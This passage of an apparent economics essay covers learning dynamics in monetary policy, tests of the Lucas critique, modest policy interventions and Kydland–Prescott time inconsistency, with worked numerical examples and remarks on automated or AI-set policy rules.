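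Even this may be slow for economic policy. With ten settings and an error of 1%, the formula gives roughly 50 deployments, ignoring constants. A social media company could manage that in a year or two. A government that revises its tax schedule once a year would need half a century, during which the economy would change for other reasons.

### A government that refits the wrong Phillips curve

Economists had studied a loop of this kind long before 2020. In his 1999 book *The conquest of American inflation*, Sargent asked why US inflation rose into the 1970s and then fell abruptly in the early 1980s, and looked for an explanation in policymakers' beliefs about the Phillips curve. QuantEcon's open online lecture *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* reproduces the book's model.

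In the model, as in the earlier inflation table, only surprise inflation lowers unemployment from 5%, and each point of surprise lowers it by one point. The public knows the government's rule and expects whatever inflation the rule implies. The government doesn't know any of this. It estimates an equation linking unemployment to current and past inflation, leaves out expectations, and chooses inflation to minimise the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. It then adds the new observation to its data and estimates the equation again.

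Suppose the government estimates that unemployment equals 10 minus inflation. Based on that estimate, its best choice is 5% inflation, which it expects to bring 5% unemployment. The public expects 5% inflation, so unemployment is 5%. The government cannot control inflation exactly, and it typically misses by about 0.3 points, which surprises the public. When inflation is 5.3%, unemployment tends to be 4.7%. The data therefore scatter along a line with a slope of −1 through the point where both are 5%, which is the line the government estimated.

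Sargent called this a self-confirming equilibrium. People's beliefs agree with all the data their actions produce, but may be wrong about actions they never take. The government thinks zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment. If it committed to zero inflation and the public knew, unemployment would stay at 5%, and the government's loss would be 25 instead of 50. In performative prediction terms, the government's equation is stable but far from optimal. Sargent (2008) noted that wrong models can survive and influence policy in such equilibria as long as they match the historical record.

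Whether the government ever escapes high inflation depends on how much weight it gives old data. When it weights all observations equally, inflation in the QuantEcon simulation stays close to 5% for 1,000 periods. In a second run, the government discounts old data by 2.5% a period, so an observation loses half its weight in about 27 periods. Inflation then drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time, creeps back toward 5% and drops again. It averages 1.41% and is below 2% in 77% of periods.

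These escapes start without a large shock, when a chance run of observations makes the estimated weights on current and past inflation add up to nearly zero instead of −1. The government correctly concludes that lasting inflation doesn't lower unemployment, and cuts inflation. For a while, the data from the low-inflation period support the new estimate. Discounting old data helps the government in this model only because the estimate it escapes is a bad one. A system that had found a good rule could drift away from it in the same way.

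Sargent, Williams and Zha fitted a version of this story to US history. In their estimates, shocks in the 1970s led the Fed to misjudge the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which caused the sharp rise in inflation. By the early 1980s its beliefs had changed enough to account for the disinflation under Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman. Their paper, *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, also explains that the misspecified equation fits so well because past data stand in for the expected inflation it omits, as they did in the earlier regression.

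The historical evidence is weaker than the fit of Sargent's model suggests, because another learning model also fits the same decades remarkably well. Sargent's model implies that refitting pulls a government toward high inflation, but the model in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* implies that it pulls toward low inflation. In that model, high inflation comes from episodes in which policymakers underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. A Bank of England paper, *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, adds that Sargent's model leaves out the changes in institutions and economic understanding since the 1970s, so its implication that high inflation will return is probably unfounded.

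### When the model is right and the data are uninformative

Sargent's government goes wrong because its equation omits expectations. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, proved in December that a system with the correct equation will generally go wrong too if it chooses its own instrument. One of their examples is a central bank for which

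inflation = α + βx + noise

The bank sets its instrument to x and must learn α, the inflation rate when it does nothing, and β, the effect of its instrument. Each period it picks the x that minimises squared inflation plus a penalty of 0.14x². The paper's numbers come from earlier work by the economist Volker Wieland, with a true α of 9 and a true β of −0.7. A bank that knew these values would set x to 10 and get inflation of 2%.

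Now suppose the bank thinks that α is about 6.1 and β is −0.35, half the true effect. It sets x to about 8.2 and forecasts inflation of 3.3%. The true equation also gives 3.3% at that setting, so the bank never sees data that contradict its estimates. To distinguish its equation from the true one, it would need to observe inflation at other values of x, but it changes x only when its estimates change. As the estimates settle, x varies less, so new data provide less information about β and the estimates move even less.

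Only a finite amount of information accumulates this way, even over unlimited time. For almost all parameter values, under any rule that responds smoothly to the estimates (and meets a mild technical condition), the estimated effect converges to a wrong value with probability one. In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers learned the return on their own spending, all starting with the same beliefs, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated their baseline sales and 44% underestimated them, depending only on luck. The theorem sets no minimum size for the error, and a bank that began with plenty of varied data could end up close to the truth. One exception is a rule that always sets x so that forecast inflation exactly equals the target, under which the estimates can converge to the true values with high probability.

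The bank could vary x on purpose. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) traces how economists assessed that option. Wieland found in 2000 that a policymaker who ignores the value of information can leave inflation persistently too high, and that the best policy is to experiment with tighter money as soon as inflation rises. Later studies found that experimenting brings only a small gain. Svensson and Williams concluded in 2008 that learning may bring substantial benefits, but that those from deliberate experiments are "modest or even insignificant". The systems in the new theorem ignore the value of information entirely, as most automated systems do when they maximise a score one period at a time.

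A successful policy can cause the same blindness on a larger scale. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* follows a 2025 paper by Sargent and Noah Williams on why the Fed was slow to raise rates when inflation surged in 2021. Their artificial Fed keeps re-estimating how long inflation lasts and how strongly it responds to the output gap, then solves for the best interest rate. By 2019 its estimates implied that inflation fades quickly and barely responds to the output gap, so in 2021 it recommended waiting. With its estimates frozen at their 2000 values, it would have raised the rate well above 4% before the actual Fed moved.

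The paper attributes those estimates to the Fed's own firmness. Persistence depends on policy here, as it did in the earlier Phillips curve example. Over the range of responses in the lecture, measured persistence falls from near 1 to about 0.5 as the central bank reacts more strongly to inflation. If the central bank then assumes that persistence is low regardless of policy and responds less strongly, persistence rises again.

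The artificial Fed's recommendations have a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates since 1991. But each quarter's calculation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalises large changes, so the recommendations would track actual rates fairly well even if the artificial Fed's beliefs were poor. The modellers also switched off learning for 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data were so extreme. Sargent and Williams acknowledge that the easy policy could instead have had fiscal causes.

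McLeay and Tenreyro described the general problem in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*. By the 2010s many economists thought the Phillips curve had weakened or vanished, because inflation seemed unrelated to the output gap. McLeay and Tenreyro assumed that the curve always holds and showed that a good central bank would make it hard to see in the data.

Suppose inflation, measured from its target, equals half the output gap plus a shock such as a jump in oil prices. The central bank minimises squared inflation plus a quarter of the squared output gap. When the shock is +1, the bank accepts an output gap of −1 and inflation of 0.5. When the shock is −1, it chooses a gap of +1 and inflation of −0.5. Spending shocks affect neither variable, because the bank offsets them completely. In the data, inflation therefore falls by half a point for each point the output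 gap rises, although on the true Phillips curve it rises by half a point. If the bank offsets spending shocks only partly, the data contain both patterns, and the estimated slope can be zero. McLeay and Tenreyro discussed several ways around the problem and found a robust Phillips curve in US data. One way is to use regional data, because a central bank with a single interest rate cannot offset a slump in one city.

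The effect of the bank's interest rate can disappear from the data in the same way. Suppose a spending shock adds s points to inflation and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. A bank that sees the shock coming raises the rate by 2s points, and inflation stays on target every time. The interest rate then varies a great deal in the data while inflation stays constant, so a regression of inflation on the interest rate gives an effect of zero. If a system refitted to that data were penalised at all for changing the rate, it would stop doing so, and the next shock would add the full s points to inflation.

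## How much have people's reactions to policy changes mattered in practice?

People's reactions have mattered a great deal when a country changed its whole monetary system, and less clearly when a central bank only adjusted its interest-rate rule. Most tests on ordinary forecasting equations found no shift after a policy change, but those tests often miss real shifts.

### Tests of the Lucas critique

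For years economists cited Lucas's 1976 paper far more often than they tested it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited the paper and found virtually no evidence in them that the critique held in actual data. Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020) report in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested* that there were 513 citations by 1990.

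The evidence against the Lucas critique came from super exogeneity tests. The researcher fits one equation for how officials set policy and another for how people behave, such as how much money they hold. If the first equation shifts and the second doesn't, people's behaviour evidently did not depend on the policy rule. Ericsson and Irons got this result for money demand in Britain and reported that numerous other studies had got it elsewhere. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the published tests, concluded that support for the critique disappeared once studies with questionable equations were discounted.

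A test that finds no shift in people's behaviour is informative only if it could have detected a real shift. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used an artificial economy in which people's reactions to policy changes were large enough to matter, and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect them in small samples.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, ran a similar experiment on interest-rate rules and concluded that the reactions themselves were small. In his simulations, the central bank follows one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. People have rational expectations and recognise the new rule at once. He took the rules from estimates of the Fed's behaviour before and after about 1980. In Taylor's estimates, for example, the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation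 in 1960–79 and by 1.53 points in 1987–97.

Rudebusch then fitted a standard forecasting model, which uses only past inflation, output and interest rates, to each half of the data and tested whether its coefficients had changed. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. In the median case, the test found a change in 6% of samples, compared with the 5% expected if nothing had changed. The highest rate was 15.8%. When he roughly doubled the sensitivity of spending to interest rates, to a value he considered fairly extreme, the rate reached 45% in one case.

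In one of Rudebusch's cases, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under the early rule and 0.73 under the later one. The gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so a test using thirty years of data under each rule would seldom detect it. Rudebusch also judged such shifts economically modest, because inflation and output responded to shocks in much the same way whichever rule had generated the data. That is debatable in this case, because with the output gap held at zero, a one-point shock raises inflation by a total of 10 points over all quarters with the early rule's coefficients and 3.7 points with the later rule's.

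The size of the simulated policy change also matters. Rudebusch's method cannot handle a rule that raises the interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. He therefore raised the early coefficient from 0.81 to 1.1 and the later one to 2.1. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) kept the early response weak, at 0.4, and then raised it to 1.5. In its model, a weak response lets expectations of higher inflation become self-fulfilling, so inflation can follow many possible paths, and shocks have larger and longer-lasting effects. The stronger rule cut the standard deviation of inflation from 2.17 points to 0.72 and its persistence from 0.69 to 0.29.

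In Lubik and Surico's simulated histories, the usual stability test detected a shift in the inflation equation only 9% of the time. The test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the policy rule changes, but here the new rule had more than halved them. Correcting for this raised the detection rate to 45% for the inflation equation, and from 3% to 17% for the output equation. With 150 quarters under each rule, or 75 years in all, the corrected test detected the inflation shift 78% of the time.

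In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no shift in the inflation or output equation, while the corrected test found shifts in both and in the equation for the Fed's interest rate. The estimated breaks came in 1980 for the Fed, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. The Lucas critique would predict that order, but one episode is not enough to separate the effect of the Fed's new rule from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Smaller outside shocks could also have calmed the economy, although in the simulations they did not reduce the persistence of inflation, which did fall in the data.

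A more recent test has the same weakness. Karimova and colleagues found support for the critique in US money demand from 1990 to 2015, a period in which the Fed began buying bonds on a huge scale. But the Fed did so because of a financial crisis, which could itself have changed how much money people wanted to hold.

Lucas's remedy was a structural model, and Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether such models were more stable. They used US data from 1966 to 1997 and three small models. In the backward-looking model, spending and inflation depended on their past values. In the two forward-looking models, they depended on what people expected to happen next. Estrella and Fuhrer split the data in 1979, when Volcker's Fed changed course, and calculated the probability that a difference as large as the one they found between the two periods would arise by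 chance. It was 35% for the backward-looking model, so they had no reason to reject that model. It was 0.15% for the better of the two forward-looking models and practically zero for the simpler one.

The simpler model failed only because its constants had shifted, as average inflation and the average output gap had changed. It also fitted very badly. After 1979 its predictions had a correlation of −0.90 with actual inflation, compared with 0.93 for the backward-looking model. But the backward-looking model did not pass every test. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data pick the date of the break, they found one in 1983, with a probability of about 2% that it was chance.

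If the Fed began aiming for lower inflation, the constants would be expected to shift. Rudebusch left such shifts out of his simulations, so his finding of small effects applies only to changes in how strongly the Fed responded to inflation and output.

### Inflation persistence under different monetary systems

The effects are much larger when countries adopt a new monetary system. In *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes*, Benati fitted inflation to its own recent values in several countries and added up the coefficients. The sum measures how persistent inflation is, like r in the earlier Phillips curve example.

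Between 1972, when the pound began to float, and October 1992, when Britain adopted an inflation target, British inflation persistence was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the price index. Under the target it was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Canada, Sweden and New Zealand went through similar changes. In the United States, persistence was between −0.06 and 0.24 when gold or silver backed the dollar, and it reached its highest level in the country's history during the inflation of the 1970s.

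Suppose a rule had been fitted to British data from 1972 to 1992 and inflation was 4 points above target. With inflation persistence of 0.9 a quarter, the model would forecast an overshoot of 2.6 points a year later. Under the inflation target, almost none of the overshoot would remain by then, so the rule would tighten policy to reduce inflation that was about to disappear anyway.

A firmer central bank would lower inflation persistence even if people behaved as before, so Benati also estimated a structural model that includes indexation, which is how far firms automatically raise their prices in line with past inflation. Many models treat indexation as a fixed feature of the economy. Under inflation targets, his estimate was about 0.3 in Canada and zero in Britain, Sweden and New Zealand. A later version of his paper reported similar results for the euro area and Switzerland. If the rest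 of his model is right, indexation was largely a response to the monetary system of the 1970s and 1980s.

The estimates for the gold standard are less reliable, since errors in old price records make inflation look less persistent than it was. The evidence on inflation targets covered little more than a decade, and for Swedish consumer prices it was too imprecise to rule out a persistence of 1. *The Impact of Monetary Strategies on Inflation Persistence* (2017), a wider study of 68 countries from 1993 to 2013, also found that explicit inflation targets reduced persistence more than implicit ones did, including during and after the financial crisis. But countries that announce a target may already be more determined to control inflation. Stated strategies can also differ from actual ones, as Dąbrowski, Janus and Mucha found in *Shades of inflation targeting* when they used persistence to classify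 36 economies.

Whether low persistence survived the inflation surge of 2021–22 is a separate question. Borio (2024), an economist at the BIS, judged that inflation targeting had helped to entrench low inflation despite the surge, but he was assessing the system's overall record, not re-estimating persistence.

These results are compatible with Rudebusch's. The rule changes he studied all took place within the post-war United States, where the Fed responded more strongly to inflation but did not announce a target. Benati's largest changes came when a country moved from a system with no clear anchor for prices to one with an explicit target.

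### Modest interventions

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offered central banks a way to check in advance whether a policy change is small enough for their old equations to remain usable. It splits the effect of a change in two. The direct effect is what the old equations predict. The expectations-formation effect is any further effect that arises when people conclude that the central bank has switched to a different policy regime. An intervention is modest if people have little reason to draw that conclusion.

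Their test divides the direct effect by its usual size, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random policy movements normally have over the same period. A result near 2 or above is a warning. Suppose each monthly policy move has the same lasting effect on the price level. Then a move of size e standard deviations, repeated for N months, gives

e × √N

A sustained move of two-thirds of a standard deviation reaches 2 after nine months, and a move half that size does so after three years, so a small departure from past policy can become conspicuous if it continues long enough.

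Leeper and Zha simulated an economy in which the central bank switches at random between low and high money growth. People see money growth but not the current regime, and they update their beliefs as rationally as the data allow. At the start they are 98% sure that the low-growth regime is in force. The table shows the effects on output four years after the intervention begins, in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

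| Extra money growth | Growth in the two regimes | Direct effect on output | Expectations-formation effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 standard deviations for 4 months | 3% and 13% | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 6.4% and 9.4% | 3.32 | −0.06 |

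The first two interventions add the same total of money shocks. In the first, people gradually become 96% sure that the regime has changed, and their reaction cancels the whole gain in output. In the second, people become almost certain within months that the regime has changed, but they change their minds when the shocks stop. The old equations would therefore be misleading for those few months and fairly accurate after four years.

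In the last row, which Leeper and Zha based on actual US money growth, the test gives a strong warning but beliefs barely change, because the two regimes are too similar to tell apart using the data. The test can also fail to warn when it should, if people already doubt that the current regime will last. Applying their approach to a model of the US economy, Leeper and Zha found that many changes the Fed routinely considers are modest, yet large enough to matter for its decisions.

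This is awkward for automated rules because a new rule is meant to last. A system that sets interest rates slightly too low at every meeting resembles the case in the first row of the table more than the one in the second, even if no single decision looks unusual.

AI tools could help firms and traders notice a new rule sooner, so fewer interventions would be modest. In Leeper and Zha's model, people already draw the best possible conclusions from money growth, so software could speed them up only by using other information, such as officials' speeches. Real traders probably fall short of that standard, so software could help them more. Brunnermeier's warning about AI agents is a forecast, and the latest stability test uses data that end in 2015, so neither can settle whether AI tools have this effect.

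### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

In 2023, McKay and Wolf published a method for predicting the effects of more than modest policy changes without using the old equations or a full structural model. It relies mainly on the measured effects of past policy surprises, both unexpected changes in the current interest rate and news about future policy. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, explain that for a large class of linear models, these effects are enough to predict what a new rule would do.

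Suppose an oil shock pushes inflation 2.5 points above target this year and 1.4 points above it next year. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 2 points this year and keeps it 1 point higher next year. It is considering a rule that would instead raise the rate by 1.5 points for every point of excess inflation. Researchers have measured the effects of two kinds of surprise:

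| Surprise | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|
| This year's rate is 1 point higher than expected | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| News that next year's rate will be 1 point higher | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The researcher looks for a mix of surprises that would make the interest rate obey the new rule in both years. In this example, the mix is the first surprise at full size and the second at half size. The rate is then 3 points higher this year and 1.5 points higher next year, while excess inflation is 2 points and then 1 point, so the rule holds in both years. If the researcher had ignored people's reactions and applied the new rule to the old inflation forecast, they would have predicted rate increases of 3.75 and 2.1 points.

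The calculation is consistent with the Lucas critique because people in these models respond to the interest rates they expect, whichever formula produces them. Following the new rule after the oil shock therefore has the same effect as keeping the old one and announcing the right changes to it at the start.

This requires the public to believe the new rule as fully as it believed the earlier news. Reactions must also be proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, which may not hold for very large changes or when interest rates are already near zero. Finally, the rule must affect people only through the policy path they expect. Lucas's seller would violate this condition, because a more erratic rule changes how she interprets a price rise.

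Researchers also have to measure a separate surprise for each future date that the rule affects, and past data rarely contain that many. In their study of US interest rates, Kitagawa and Martinalli chose a path for eight quarters but could identify only three kinds of surprise, so announcing the path could fix expected rates in only some of those quarters.

Their main contribution, in October 2026, concerns what a policymaker should do when the measured effects are uncertain. The usual practice, which they call the plug-in rule, is to treat the best estimates as exact. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point and estimates that each point on the interest rate lowers it by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The plug-in rule raises the rate by 2 points, and the average squared miss is 0.25. A rise of 1.6 points falls slightly short on average, but any error in the estimate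 has less effect, so the average squared miss is 0.20. The economist William Brainard studied this kind of problem in 1967.

Kitagawa and Martinalli extended that reasoning to whole paths of policy. They simulated decisions with a model fitted to US data and compared the plug-in rule with a Bayes rule, which averages over the plausible values of the effects. The Bayes rule had the lower expected loss in at least 95% of the simulated cases. They also measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policymaker who knows the true effects. The plug-in rule's median regret was almost 8 times the Bayes rule's when each policy move came as a surprise, and 3 times the Bayes rule's when the central bank announced the path in advance.

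They then asked what each rule would have recommended at the start of 2006. When every move was a surprise, both rules recommended much tighter policy than the Fed adopted. But this required large surprises every quarter, and the public would be unlikely to keep being surprised. When the central bank announced its path in advance, the Bayes rule recommended moderate tightening followed by easing, while the plug-in rule's path changed shape and even sign. A system that relied on point estimates could have reversed its advice because of what it assumed the public expected.

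## Should the system be bound by a rule or free to choose afresh each time?

The method for predicting a new rule's effects from past surprises assumes that the public believes the rule. People have good reason to doubt it if the policymaker will later want to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker can be tempted to break its own rule even with full knowledge of the economy and the same goals as the public.

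"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but if houses existed it would pay for dams and levees to protect them. If it announces that it will never build a dam, buyers who understand the government will ignore this, because once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the better choice. They will build houses anyway, and the government will pay to protect them. A law against building on the plain would avoid the cost of both the houses and the dams.

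Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the policymaker who judged it best at the start would later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The cause is a missing term in the later calculation. Suppose people take an action x this year based on the policy g they expect next year. The full effect of g on welfare is

(effect of g with x fixed) + (effect of g on x) × (effect of x on welfare)

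By next year x has already happened, so a policymaker choosing afresh considers only the part before the plus sign. The rest is the policy's effect through expectations, which was the reason for making the promise.

### Inflation with and without a promise

Kydland and Prescott applied the argument to inflation, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) developed it into a theory of why inflation was so high. In both models, as in the earlier Phillips curve example, only surprise inflation lowers unemployment. Barro and Gordon also assumed that society would like unemployment below its natural rate, because taxes and unemployment benefits make people work less than is efficient.

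Suppose each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and policy aims for unemployment 2 points below the natural rate. The loss is

p² + (2 − (p − pe))²

where p is inflation and pe is the inflation people expected. The p² counts the harm from inflation, and the other term counts how far unemployment is from the target. A policymaker who takes pe as given gets the lowest loss by choosing

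p = 1 + pe/2

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment compared with natural rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker promises zero and keeps the promise | 0% | 0% | same | 4 |
| Policymaker promises zero, then chooses afresh | 0% | 1% | 1 point lower | 2 |
| People now expect 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points lower | 4.5 |
| People now expect 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 0.25 points lower | 6.1 |
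| Expectations catch up | 2% | 2% | same | 8 |

Breaking the promise helps only once. People then raise their inflation forecasts, and each time the policymaker's best response is to set inflation a little above them. At 2%, the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra jobs, so the policymaker stops raising it. Compared with keeping the promise, inflation is then 2 points higher, unemployment is no lower, and the loss is twice as large.

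Choosing zero inflation for one year would not solve the policymaker's problem. If people still expected 2%, unemployment would rise 2 points above the natural rate and the loss would be 16.

More generally, inflation settles at s × w × g, where s is how much a point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment, w is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation, and g is the gap between the natural rate of unemployment and the target. Barro and Gordon assumed the target was a fixed fraction of the natural rate. If the natural rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the target rises from 3% to 4.5%, g rises from 2 to 3, and inflation settles at 3%. They noted that the US natural rate was thought to have risen significantly over the previous 10 to 15 years, when inflation had also been high.

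A policymaker who cares about the future may keep a promise without being bound. Suppose people expect zero inflation until they see any other rate, and then expect 2% forever. Breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces the loss by 2 this year but adds 4 to it every year afterwards. This is worthwhile only if the policymaker gives each year's loss less than a third of the weight of the previous year's.

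Reputation constrains a policymaker less if people forgive quickly. Suppose they expect 2% inflation for only one year after a broken promise, and the policymaker counts next year's loss at a quarter of this year's. Breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces this year's loss by 2 and adds only 1 in present terms to next year's, so nobody should believe the promise. The lowest inflation rate the policymaker would stick to is about 0.67%. In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon likewise found that reputation generally produces an outcome between discretion and the ideal rule. They also pointed out that reputation fails if everyone knows when the policymaker's last period will be, or if people cannot tell whether high inflation came from policy or bad luck. The last-period problem can still arise when software sets policy, because the officials who can retrain it have terms of office.

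### Why a more capable system has the same problem

An AI system in the policymaker's place might receive new data every quarter, including an accurate survey of expected inflation, and know the correct equation for unemployment. If it chooses the inflation rate with the lowest loss each time, its choices will rise row by row through the table to 2%, because it treats expected inflation as a given, like last quarter's output. A better forecasting model would only make it calculate 1 + pe/2 more precisely.

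The government in Sargent's model also settled on high inflation, but its equation left out expectations. Here the equation is right and the outcome is still bad. In the terms of performative prediction, 2% inflation is stable and zero is optimal. Kydland and Prescott simulated this loop too, with policymakers who re-estimated their model after each policy change and then chose the best policy again. For some plausible economies, the process did not settle and made the economy less stable. For most, it settled on a policy that was best in each period, given the situation, but worse than a rule.

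To do better than a system that chooses afresh each time, the designers have to choose a whole formula, comparing candidates by the expectations each would produce, and then keep it fixed. Freezing a trained system is a commitment only if people believe that nobody will retrain it when surprising them would be useful. A central bank that retrains its system every month on fresh data is exercising discretion, even if no human changes the system's decisions.

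Another remedy is to have the system aim only for the natural rate. The loss is then p² + (p − pe)² and the best choice is pe/2, so inflation settles at zero without any promise. This removes Barro and Gordon's problem, but not time inconsistency in general. Clarida, Galí and Gertler found in *The Science of Monetary Policy* that a credible commitment can still improve outcomes when the central bank isn't trying to push output above its natural level.

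Suppose an oil shock adds one point to inflation this year only. Inflation each year also includes the output gap and the inflation people expect for the following year. The bank minimises the sum of squared inflation and squared output gaps over two years, after which inflation and output are at target.

If the bank chooses afresh each year, it sets the gap at −0.5 this year and zero next year. Inflation is 0.5% and then zero, and the total loss is 0.50. If it can commit, it does better by promising a gap of −0.2 next year as well. People then expect inflation of −0.2% next year, which lowers inflation now, so this year's gap only has to be −0.4. Inflation is 0.4% this year and the total loss is 0.40. But next year the oil shock will be over, and the bank would prefer a gap of zero. If people foresee this, the promise won't lower inflation this year.

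### What changed in 1979

These models show why a binding rule could help. Much of the historical evidence instead concerns whether central banks do better with some systematic responses than others.

Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated how the Fed responded to expected inflation before and after Volcker became chairman in 1979. They estimated that before 1979 it raised interest rates by about 0.8 points for each extra point of expected inflation (0.75 in a later version of the paper). A response that weak can make a rise in expected inflation self-fulfilling, as in Lubik and Surico's model, because borrowing becomes cheaper after inflation and people spend more. Under Volcker and his successor Alan Greenspan, the Fed raised rates by more than the rise in expected inflation, which made borrowing more expensive in real terms and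 ruled out such spirals. The requirement that interest rates rise by more than inflation is called the Taylor principle.

Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, rechecked this finding with statistical methods that remain reliable when the data contain little information. He again found a weak response before 1979, but the evidence for the later period was inconclusive because the range of plausible estimates was very wide. He showed that a strong response would itself produce this uncertainty, because a central bank that keeps expected inflation steady leaves few large movements in it from which to measure the response.

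Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, challenged the result for the earlier period as well. Clarida and his colleagues had used data as revised years later. Orphanides instead used the forecasts and output gap estimates that Fed staff had prepared for each meeting, and estimated the Fed's pre-1979 response to inflation at 1.64, about twice their estimate. By this measure, the Fed had followed the Taylor principle before 1979 too.

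In his account, the Fed's mistake was a strong response to a number that was wrong. Productivity growth had slowed, and officials were slow to notice. They thought the economy could produce far more than it could, so the output gap looked deeply negative when it was not. Up to mid-1979 the estimates were too low by 4.9 points on average. If the rule responds to inflation with coefficient β and to the output gap with coefficient γ, a lasting error of x points in the gap pushes inflation above target by

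γx/(β − 1)

With his estimates for the earlier period, this comes to about 4.4 points, so a Fed aiming for 2% inflation would have ended up above 6%. If the Fed had made the same errors but responded to the gap as weakly as he estimated it did after 1979, inflation would have overshot by 1.7 points.

The same calculation works for any rule of this kind. In the original Taylor rule β is 1.5 and γ is 0.5, so each point of lasting error in the estimated output gap adds a point to inflation. A popular variant raises γ to 1, which doubles the effect. Raising β to 2 and keeping γ at 0.5 halves the original effect. Automation would not have prevented this error, because the formula would have used the same staff estimates.

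### Do rule-like periods turn out better?

Taylor has long argued that the US economy does better when the Fed behaves predictably. He dated the rule-like era to 1985–2003 and classed the years before and after it as ad hoc. Inflation was low and growth steady in that era, while the years around it included the inflation of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2007–09. But he already knew how the economy had done when he classified the periods.

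Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Deviations from rules-based policy and their effects*, removed that weakness by using a statistical test to choose the dates. They calculated the gap between the actual federal funds rate and the rate from a Taylor-type rule, using only data available at the time, and looked for dates when the average size of the gap changed. Measured against the original Taylor rule, policy was rules-based until 1974, discretionary from 1974 to 1985, rules-based again until 2000, and discretionary from 2001 to 2013. These dates differ in part from Taylor (2011), which described interest rates in both the 1960s and the 1970s as discretionary and too low.

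They then compared average losses, weighting squared deviations of inflation and output equally. According to Cochrane and colleagues, losses in the discretionary periods were 3.17 times those in the rules-based periods with the original Taylor rule as the benchmark, 1.85 times with the larger coefficient on the output gap, and 1.70 times with a rule estimated from the Fed's own behaviour. In 2018 the same team tried 400 combinations of coefficients, and the discretionary periods were worse in all but a very few.

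Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, extended the comparison to nine countries and found the same association, mainly for inflation. His US figures show where the difference comes from:

| US periods, by distance from the original Taylor rule | Loss from inflation | Loss from output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like | 6.36 | 4.19 | 10.55 |
| Intermediate | 1.07 | 4.27 | 5.34 |
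| Discretionary | 27.65 | 6.93 | 34.58 |

Inflation accounts for almost 90% of the gap in results between rule-like and discretionary periods, and that gap largely reflects one episode, the 1970s and early 1980s. The best results came in the short intermediate period, when the Fed followed the rule less closely than in the 1990s.

All these studies define discretion as distance from a Taylor-type formula, not as choosing afresh without a commitment. The Fed was no more bound by a formula in 1995 than in 1975. The studies also ignore whether the rate was too high or too low, so they put Volcker's campaign against inflation in the discretionary era. His interest rates were well above what the formula prescribed, and Teryoshin's US data show rule-like policy resuming only at the end of 1984, when most of the disinflation was over.

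Poor economic outcomes can also cause measured deviations from a rule, rather than the other way round. Suppose a central bank always responds to inflation with a coefficient of 1.2 and researchers compare it with a rule that uses 1.5. The bank's interest rate will differ from the rule's by 0.3 points when inflation is 1 point above target, and by 2.4 points when inflation is 8 points above target. The bank appears to use more discretion in the bad years, although its behaviour has not changed. In Teryoshin's tests, the most robust US result was that economic losses helped to predict later deviations from the rule. Deviations from the original Taylor rule also helped to predict later losses from inflation, though usually not losses from output.

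He found better evidence for rules where a policy change came first. Britain's average distance from the Taylor rule fell from 11.83 points between 1974 and 1981 to 0.86 between 1995 and 2007, after the country adopted an inflation target. But an inflation target, unlike an interest-rate formula, sets a goal for the central bank and leaves it free to decide how to reach it.

Luck is another explanation for the calm years. Orphanides listed studies that attributed much of the improvement after the early 1980s to smaller outside shocks or to structural changes, such as firms using better information technology. Smaller shocks would also make policy look rule-like, since they produce smaller deviations. The cross-country comparisons make luck less convincing as the whole explanation, but inflation rose and fell in many of these countries at about the same time, so they are not nine independent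 experiments.

### Which formula, and what a formula leaves out

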